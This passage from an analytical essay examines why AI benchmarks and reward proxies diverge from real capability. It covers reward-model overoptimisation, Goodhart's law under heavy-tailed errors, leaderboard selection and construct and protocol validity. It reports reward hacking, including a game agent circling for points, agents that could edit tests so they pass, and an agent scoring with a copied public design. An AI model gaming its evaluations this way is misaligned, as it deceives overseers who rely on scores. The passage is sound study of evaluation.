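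| Capability | Estimated base | Share of people who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |

The last column follows from how the levels are defined. Before this calibration, a model at level 3 in both comprehension and volume would have seemed equally exceptional at both.

The estimates are probably not good enough for this. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on smaller steps, such as predicting the results of all participants from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the models' typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points. The same assumption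 gave an error of 13 points there, and its predictions correlated better with the true results than any model's did. The models' estimates were nearly useless for one group of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

The world population is also an easy group to beat. It includes babies and people with dementia, as the paper's ethics statement acknowledges, so a system can reach the average human level without matching a healthy, educated adult. Romero and colleagues answer that the choice of reference matters little once the scale is fixed, because any group can be placed on it, just as anything can be measured in metres. This is a good answer if people report the level itself, but it doesn't help if they shorten the result to "above human level".

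### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to measuring AI against people. They argue that benchmarks steer development, so a field that mostly measures whether AI can do a task in place of a person will build substitutes for people. They expect inequality to increase as a result, and developers to neglect skills that make a system a good partner, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. They would rather measure how much better people do their work with the system than without it.

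GDPval's own data show that the two measurements can come apart. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time a professional would need if they let a model try a task once, reviewed the result and did the task themselves whenever the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

If a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task when that work isn't good enough, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the professional's time without help. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average without help, and a review took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was only 12.5%, so using it would have lengthened the work to about 464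 minutes.

This result was calculated, not measured in a trial with real teams. The calculation assumes that the professional throws away an inadequate draft instead of correcting it, which makes the models look less useful. It also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that a reviewer misses, which makes them look more useful. Still, a benchmark that reported only speed or win rate would not show that GPT-4o could slow its user down.

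Experiments with people support this. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people did not always perform best with the most accurate AI system, because they found it hard to predict when a complex model would be wrong. Chen and Chan studied creative work and found that non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stayed too close to it.

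Choosing the people is a problem again with team scores, and a harder one, because the result depends on the participants' skill at working with AI as well as their skill at the task. Kulveit and colleagues call skill at working with AI a particularly important confounder. If a team solves 90% of its tasks, the model may have contributed a great deal or nothing. Such studies are also slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest simulated users for quick checks, but concede that these probably underrepresent the biases, fatigue and variety of real people. They also warn that any automatic measure of good collaboration needs validation before developers train on it.

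Testing systems alone is still useful, because an employer deciding whether to automate a job and a regulator worried about systems that act without supervision both need to know what a system does without help. Romero and colleagues add that policymakers and the public have a sense of what people can do, which makes human comparisons easier to understand than an abstract score. Kulveit and colleagues would also keep these tests as a cheap first screening and save studies with real participants for systems close to release.

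For a first study, they propose giving programmers real problems from open-source software. One group would work alone, a second would work side by side with an AI system, and a third would hand work back and forth with it. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone. The study would measure how many problems each group solved and how well, and whether the programmers were better or worse afterwards at solving new problems without help. The two solo conditions, which make up the familiar contest between human and machine, are both necessary for measuring how much the partnership adds.

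## How do other proxies in machine learning fail?

Most of the human-referenced targets described so far failed even though nobody had trained a system to meet them. In other areas of machine learning, researchers have trained systems to optimize a proxy and recorded where it diverged from their actual goal. Their results make it easier to distinguish proxies that fail when systems are optimized for them from proxies that were poor measures from the start.

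### Optimising against a reward model

Developers who tune a chatbot on human preferences can't ask a person about every answer, so they optimise the score of a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and used them as proxies. The true aim was a high gold score, which the researchers could compute for any answer.

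They applied pressure through best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking the answer, and through reinforcement learning. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so here it is a distance from the starting point and not from human text. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score R set to zero at the start, the results followed two formulas:

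- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

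OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically moved the model about 10 nats of KL divergence from its starting point before the true objective began to fall. If the formula holds that far out, the true objective would return to its starting level at about 74 nats. These distances aren't directly comparable with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a given change in score.

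If the proxy's errors were ordinary bell-shaped noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimised answers become unlike any that the reward model learned from. In their set-up, penalising KL divergence helped no more than stopping early would have. The gold score peaked at about the same KL distance for a larger language model as for a smaller one.

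One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The top choice among 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself only a proxy for people's judgment, so the experiment measures how one proxy departs from another.

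### How much pressure the data can bear

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to better results, but no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Annotators compare M pairs, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain can't exceed

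σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence in nats. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and a developer can't do better than to pick the best of those. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling.

Collecting more data raises the limit on gains slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer suited every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons would support about 7 nats of optimisation and a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, while 300,000 would support about 13 nats and a gain of at most 5.2. Five hundred times the data would therefore raise the maximum gain by less than 40%. If only one answer in a hundred suited a prompt, even 300,000 comparisons would support fewer than 9 nats.

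To test the dependence on data, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger ones. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95% or 96%. The experiment used no human labels. Its largest n corresponds to only about 8 nats, so the best-trained proxies may not have reached their peaks. Although the bound explains why gains stop, it doesn't explain why they turn into losses.

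Quality can rise and then fall under optimization even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on pairs of answers, and measured quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than any particular equation. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

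### Summaries that score well on ROUGE

Researchers used text metrics as rewards before they used learned reward models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several teams that used reinforcement learning to train summarisation models on ROUGE and translation models on BLEU. In the earlier example of the rejected proposal, such training would push a translation model towards the version that reverses the meaning.

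Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Choosing the best of 2,048 corresponds to 6.6 nats of optimisation. They did the same with reward models trained on human comparisons. Human labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the ones the posts' writers had supplied. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster.

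An early version of the reward model also failed when the team optimized against it too strongly. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher reward corresponded to lower human preference. For the final models, the team stopped at 14 and 18 nats. At 18 nats, labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time.

ROUGE also became less informative without anyone optimising for it. When labelers compared two summaries from models trained only to imitate human ones, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model tuned on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Those summaries were better, and perhaps also more alike, and counting shared words no longer helped to predict which one labelers preferred. The log-probability of a summary, a form of proxy (b), did no better on them, but the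 reward models still matched labelers' choices 62% of the time.

The human references can be a poor target. On a standard collection of news articles, labelers rated the human-written highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23, or 5.68 after adjusting for length. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which the opening sentences scored much higher than the highlights. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and in 10 they added facts that weren't in the article. A system that reproduced the highlights word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, but labelers would rate it slightly below a program that copies the first three sentences.

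### A preference margin and three logic questions

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, and the preference margin measures how far training has moved the two apart. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) examined whether a larger margin is associated with better reasoning. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the margin and a score on logic questions was −0.91, so a developer who chose the version with the largest margin would tend to get one of the worst at logic.

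This result is much narrower than it appears. It comes from 13 training runs of 200 steps each, which differed only in a setting called β, and the logic score was based on three questions. The score measures how much more probable the right answer is than a wrong one. In a separate test, Pollanen tried three values of β and three learning rates, and the score stayed negative at all of them. Pollanen describes this model's logic as "frozen". The correlation therefore concerns changes in how badly the model did on questions it was mostly getting wrong. For Mistral 7B, the correlation between margin and logic was +0.27.

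Even so, selecting the Mistral version with the largest margin, 8.3, would have given a logic score of −0.38. The version with the second-largest margin, 7.3, had the best logic score, +0.16. Near that version's setting, though, the score could change sign when Pollanen repeated the training with a different random seed, so a single run is weak evidence.

It is also unclear how the runs rank by optimisation pressure. Pollanen treats a larger β as more pressure. But in the usual derivation, as in the formula Tan and colleagues used for tuned models, β is the weight on staying close to the original model, so a larger β would mean less pressure. The study is a warning against choosing a model by its margin alone, but it doesn't show a rise and fall as optimisation increases.

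### A boat race and a leaderboard

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and got a high score without finishing the race.

A developer can also raise its score on a proxy without training on it, by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the more helpful one, and these votes determine each model's rating (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and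 Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning 64% of votes instead of 50%.

This is best-of-n sampling with models in place of answers, and with n = 10 it amounts to only 1.4 nats. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. How misleading the result is depends on the source of that spread. If the ten versions are identical and their scores differ only by a measurement error of 10 points, the best score is about 15 points too high, and fresh votes would remove the excess. But if the versions really differ by 65 points, the company has found a better model, at least by Arena voters' judgment, and it would be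 odd to object to its release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the real Arena in which submitting several versions brought an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so. If a company picks the version whose style suits the prompts popular on the Arena, the version's rating will hold up under fresh votes but may not carry over to other uses. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of this kind of overfitting.

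The table sets the cases side by side.

| Proxy | True aim | Optimisation | Where they parted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Answers people prefer | Reinforcement learning | After about 10 nats |
| ROUGE | Summaries people prefer | Best of up to 2,048 (6.6 nats) | Sooner than for the reward models, at lower quality |
| Preference margin (Llama 2 7B) | Correct logic | 200 steps at each of 13 settings | Across the range of settings, with no clear peak |
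| Points in CoastRunners | Finishing the race | Reinforcement learning | When circling earned more than racing |
| Published Arena rating | Quality as users see it | Best of 10 versions (1.4 nats) | From the second version on, if scores are noisy |

### Goodhart's law or a bad definition?

A reward model's scores track the quality of ordinary answers fairly well and become unreliable only when someone optimises against them. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Usually, quality rises with the score at first, then falls as the score keeps rising. A developer who can occasionally measure quality directly, for example by asking a few labelers, can see where it peaks and stop optimising there.

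The likelihood trap, described earlier, belongs in the same group, because likelihood was misleading only when a search selected for it. So does Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, also described earlier, whose only purpose was to convince the judges in their Turing test.

A badly placed human-output threshold gives wrong verdicts even when nobody optimizes against it. Small models beat people at next-token prediction although nobody had built them for that, and a paper-length test of indistinguishability would probably reject a machine that is an excellent scientist the first time it was run. Other errors of definition are the narrow tests in SWE-bench, the wrong answers in FrontierMath's key, and the level of human agreement on figure ratings, which a constant guess could exceed. In these cases there is no peak at which to stop training, so a developer who trains less will get the same wrong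 verdict. Someone has to move the threshold, correct the key or measure something else.

Goodhart effects are harder to tell from errors of definition when a proxy works for weak systems and fails for strong ones. Examples include ROUGE's falling agreement with labelers, an answer key with a few mistakes, and the Remote Labor Index's AI judge, which was too lenient with newer systems. These seem better described as errors of definition that took time to show than as extremal Goodhart effects. The systems did improve past the range where the old relationship held, but Manheim and Garrabrant require that optimisation cause the collapse, and here developers were improving the capability itself, or something close to it. New questions written and checked as carelessly as the old ones would therefore have the same flaw in their answer key, even if no model had ever seen them.

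Researchers also disagree about how Goodhart's law relates to overfitting, which occurs when a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues suggest treating overfitting as a special case of the law, with the score on a limited sample as the proxy for general performance. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation, in which it says the reward model's scores improve on new prompts too, so the fault lies in what the developer measures and not in a failure to generalise. Both descriptions can fit the same training run, because the language model can generalise well, earning high rewards on new prompts, while the reward model generalises badly, misjudging unfamiliar kinds of answers. The distinction determines how to fix a benchmark, since hidden test questions expose a model that has memorised the public ones but not one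 that has learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

Other failures require both a faulty definition and optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that people trained by choosing between video clips, which learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges' view was misleading from the start, but a robot moving at random would hardly ever have found the position that fooled them. Gao and colleagues count this mismatch between people's labels and their intentions as a second source of over-optimisation, though the labels could equally be called the wrong definition. The points in CoastRunners are similar, because they measure how well someone is racing reasonably well as long as the player is trying to win.

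SWE-bench has both problems. Models can benefit from remembering the original patches, and the narrow tests reject some correct solutions. Keeping the patches out of the training data would fix only the first problem.

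## Under what conditions does a proxy follow the capability?

Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know whether a higher score means a more capable system. Researchers have proved several results about this. Some concern selection, which means scoring finished systems and picking the highest scorer, as people do with most benchmarks. Others concern agents trained to maximise the proxy, and these apply only partly to benchmarks.

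### Picking the top score when errors are normal

The simplest model treats the score M as the capability G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Suppose capability and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 across all the systems someone might test. If a system scores 4, both terms probably contributed, because a capability of 2 with an error of 2 is much more likely than a capability of 4 with no error, or an error of 4 in an average system. The expected capability is 2, half the score, and about 95% of systems with this score have a capability between 0.6 and 3.4.

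Selecting on the score therefore still helps. A system that scores 6 has an expected capability of 3, and expected capability never falls as the score rises. The only harm is that anyone who takes the winner's score at face value will, on average, overestimate its capability, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If capability has variance a, the error has variance b and the two have covariance c, then for high scores the expected capability is the score multiplied by

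(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The assumption that capability varies more than the error (a > b) guarantees that this factor is positive. Without it, the factor can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher-scoring systems tend to be less capable. But such a score was already negatively correlated with capability before anyone selected on it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and capability among the selected systems falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all systems but only about 0.27 among the one in 430 that score above 4. They call this case benign because the selected systems are still good (their average capability is 2.2). But the score is a weak guide to which of them is best, so small differences at the top of a leaderboard deserve little weight.

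### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with stock market returns. Suppose the error has the heavy-tailed density 2 / [π(1 + x²)²] instead of a normal one. Its variance is still 1, so the correlation between score and capability is still 0.71, but the relationship between them is quite different at high scores.

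| Score | Expected capability, normal errors | Expected capability, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a system that scores 10 is about 18,000 times more likely to have a capability of 0 and an error of 10 than to have 5 of each. Almost the whole score is then error, and the system's capability is probably close to average. About one system in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with less than one in a trillion when errors are normal. A developer who tests thousands of versions will find a few of these systems and may well release one.

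El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens among the top scores for several distributions of capability and error, assuming the two are independent. A power law is a common heavy-tailed distribution. An exponential distribution has a thinner tail than a power law but a thicker one than a bell curve.

| Capability | Error | Among ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | Expected capability stops rising |
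| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, very slowly |
| Bounded | Power law | Expected capability rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an almost perfect measure |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

In the exponential case, errors that exceed the threshold do so by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is, so raising it gives no more information about capability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its lowest possible value, so the third row of the table is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

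Heavy-tailed errors do no damage if capability has an even heavier tail, as in the fourth row, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extremely capable system than from a large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9 that share is about half, and for 0.99 it is 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The actual limit depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, and can be much looser. In one of the paper's own examples, with power laws for both goal and error, the rule would allow only the top 0.4%, yet selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the score stays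 informative until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that even with a correlation of 0.8, the version that scores best on the measure can fall far short of the best true value.

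### How heavy are the tails in practice?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting every system that scores above a threshold, assuming that error and capability are independent. If the error has a light enough tail and capability has no upper limit, the expected capability of the selected systems grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of capability, their expected capability instead approaches the average of all systems, so choosing a system by its benchmark score becomes no better than picking one at random.

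The main results of Kwa and colleagues concern training with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. They prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, this penalty doesn't guarantee a more useful model. A model can get an enormous reward by giving an absurdly overrated answer on very rare occasions, which hardly changes its KL divergence and doesn't make it more useful. This result doesn't carry over to a benchmark that only scores finished systems, because scoring doesn't involve the penalty.

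They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards but found no rewards high enough to matter. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If these tails are light, the fall in true quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent. They give an example in which dependence holds capability down even though errors are normal and average zero at every level of capability. In the example, capability is normally distributed with variance 1, and only systems with a capability between −1 and 1 have any error, with variance 4. A score of 10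 then almost certainly comes from a system in that range, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a capability of 10. However high the score threshold, the expected capability of the systems that pass it never rises much above 1.

Errors on a benchmark scored as a percentage can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because no error can exceed 100 points. But the same reasoning applies to the systems near the top. Suppose one system in 100 has seen the answers and scores above 95% whatever its capability, while one in 1,000 of the others also scores above 95%. Then about 91% of the systems scoring above 95% have seen the answers. If the field improves until one in ten of the others scores that high, the share drops to about 9%. The benchmark and the rate of leakage stay the same, but a score of 96% is good evidence of capability only after the field has improved.

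Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the tail results to general-purpose AI. They argue that no developer can write down everything people want from such a system, and that training never meets even the written objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are limited. The system's behaviour will therefore differ from what its developer intended, and can do so in any of the many respects the objective leaves open. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default", that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

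The first part of this argument is convincing, but the step to a default is weaker. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved their results for particular distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and not knowing how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested are mild evidence against the default. The proposed remedy, stopping early "with a safety margin", also requires some idea of where the danger begins, which is the problem it is meant to solve. The conclusion is milder still for benchmarks, because people can often check a few top-scoring systems in some other way before relying on them, and would then notice if the scores no longer reflected capability.

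### When is a proxy impossible to game?

All these results concern averages, so a proxy can pass and still rank some pairs of systems wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard. A policy is a rule for how an agent behaves, and a proxy is unhackable if it never scores one policy above another that has a higher true reward. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may give a good policy and a better one the same score.

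Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Small changes in value can also matter. A proxy that counts clean rooms works if the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom (2.5 points) above the kitchen alone.

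Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. For example, the proxy that rewards attic and bedroom gives the same score to a robot that always cleans only the attic and one that always cleans the attic and kitchen. That tie is harmless, but if the second robot skips the attic at random one time in ten, the proxy ranks it below the first (0.9 against 1), even though the owner gets 1.9 points from it and only 1 from the first.

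For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. This case is the closest to a benchmark that scores a fixed list of finished systems. But the theorem doesn't establish that any particular benchmark is such a proxy, and each system added to the list can create a pair that the benchmark ranks wrongly.

The definition is probably too strict for most purposes. Skalse and colleagues point out that it also counts a pair as a failure if the proxy undervalues a brilliant policy that no agent would ever find, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. For benchmarks, it is more useful to know how often the proxy ranks pairs wrongly, and by how much, than whether it ever does.

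### What the proxy leaves out

The attic example shows the danger of leaving something out of the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in a setting where a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Since all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, the agent can keep improving the ones in its objective by taking resources from the rest.

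In their example, a platform recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community). The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The agent's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 2 each and the other two at 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the agent shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The agent keeps going because its objective is still improving. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

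Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person it is meant to serve arbitrarily badly off if, roughly, two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns usually ensure. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.

They also prove that if the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the agent wastes no resources, then small improvements in the objective are real improvements. In the example, this holds until all four attributes reach 5. The person should then replace the objective, and doing so regularly keeps the agent useful.

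These theorems are about optimising agents. A benchmark that covers only exam questions gives no information about a system's other skills, but it doesn't harm them, because scoring a finished system takes no resources away from anything. The theorems become relevant when developers use the benchmark to decide what to work on, because their staff and computing power are limited. A benchmark that fairly sampled a system's skills last year may then overstate them this year.

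A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 20 points and reaching it again takes 100 moves, while waiting at the intermediate step earns 1 point per move. Repeatedly reaching the goal earns about 0.2 points per move, so an agent that maximises the proxy waits forever at the intermediate step. In ordinary systems, being at that step was probably correlated with reaching the goal. Rewarding the step directly breaks that correlation, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

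### Correlated for which systems?

A correlation such as 0.71 or 0.8 is always relative to some population. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward when an agent follows a stated base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy then earns a lower true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, because ranking a few policies wrongly doesn't count as reward hacking unless optimisation produces a policy worse than the base policy.

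A benchmark's counterpart to the base policy is the set of systems on which someone checked that its scores follow capability. That check is weak evidence about systems of a different kind. ROUGE, for example, stopped predicting labelers' choices once the summaries came from a model tuned on human preferences.

The definition also distinguishes a useless proxy from a harmful one. In the table with heavy-tailed errors, a system with a score of 20 has an expected capability of 0.2. The score is nearly useless, but choosing by it is still slightly better than picking a system at random, so it is not harmful by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

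### The same proxy with weaker and stronger agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once the agent pursuing it is sufficiently capable. They also argue that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

One definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorant agent. An agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes is useless but fairly safe, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably just fall over. An agent that knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal is much worse, because it may rearrange everything to suit that goal. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values of the outcomes these two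 agents produce. To keep a very capable agent above the threshold, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

The theory assumes an agent that always finds the best policy for its objective, which no current system does, and it doesn't tell a developer how much capability is the right amount. Few benchmarks give a system the means to cause a catastrophe. But a milder version of the pattern is familiar from tests in which an AI agent uses tools to complete a task. If the score is the number of software tests passed, a weak agent can raise it only by repairing the program, while a stronger one may also find a way to edit the tests. The score then follows capability among weak agents and becomes unreliable among strong ones. Because the agent may itself be searching for a high score during such a benchmark, the results about optimising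 agents apply to it much more directly than to a system that is only scored.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had to measure things they couldn't observe long before AI researchers did. They call a quantity like intelligence or extraversion a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs, and traces the core of the idea of construct validity to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl.

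*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) divides this question into several checks for benchmarks. A test has face validity if it looks plausible at first sight. It has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the capability, a condition the attic-only proxy violated. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests for similar capabilities, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with those of tests for unrelated ones.

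If several mathematics benchmarks each measure the same capability plus an independent error, with equal variances as in the first example, any two of them correlate at only 0.5, because each shares just half its variance with the capability. Averaging the scores reduces the error, as it does with people's ratings. If a system averages 4 on four such benchmarks, its expected capability is 3.2, compared with 2 for a single score of 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to defend against Goodhart's law.

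If scores on four mathematics benchmarks correlate as closely with scores on a history test as with each other, they may mostly reflect something general, such as how much computing power went into training. The benchmarks can also correlate because they share a flaw. If the training data contain the answers to all four, for example, averaging the scores won't remove the error. The correlations are also established only for the systems tested, so even a benchmark with excellent construct validity today may lose it with the next kind of model.

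### Protocol validity

Shao and colleagues extend the idea to benchmarks for AI agents. An agent can also read files, search the web and change its environment, so a sound set of tasks and a sensible score are not enough. Success must also depend on the capability, a requirement mentioned earlier, which they call protocol validity.

Their audit looks for a chain of three events. The benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the agent gets credit for the result. An agent that opens a file with the answers but ignores them doesn't count, and neither does one that copies wrong answers and scores nothing. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the damage as

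gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known design, with 60 comparisons, was public. The agent submitted that design and received full marks, and there is no sign in the record that it had searched for a solution itself. It broke no rule, but the score is not evidence that it can design such a network.

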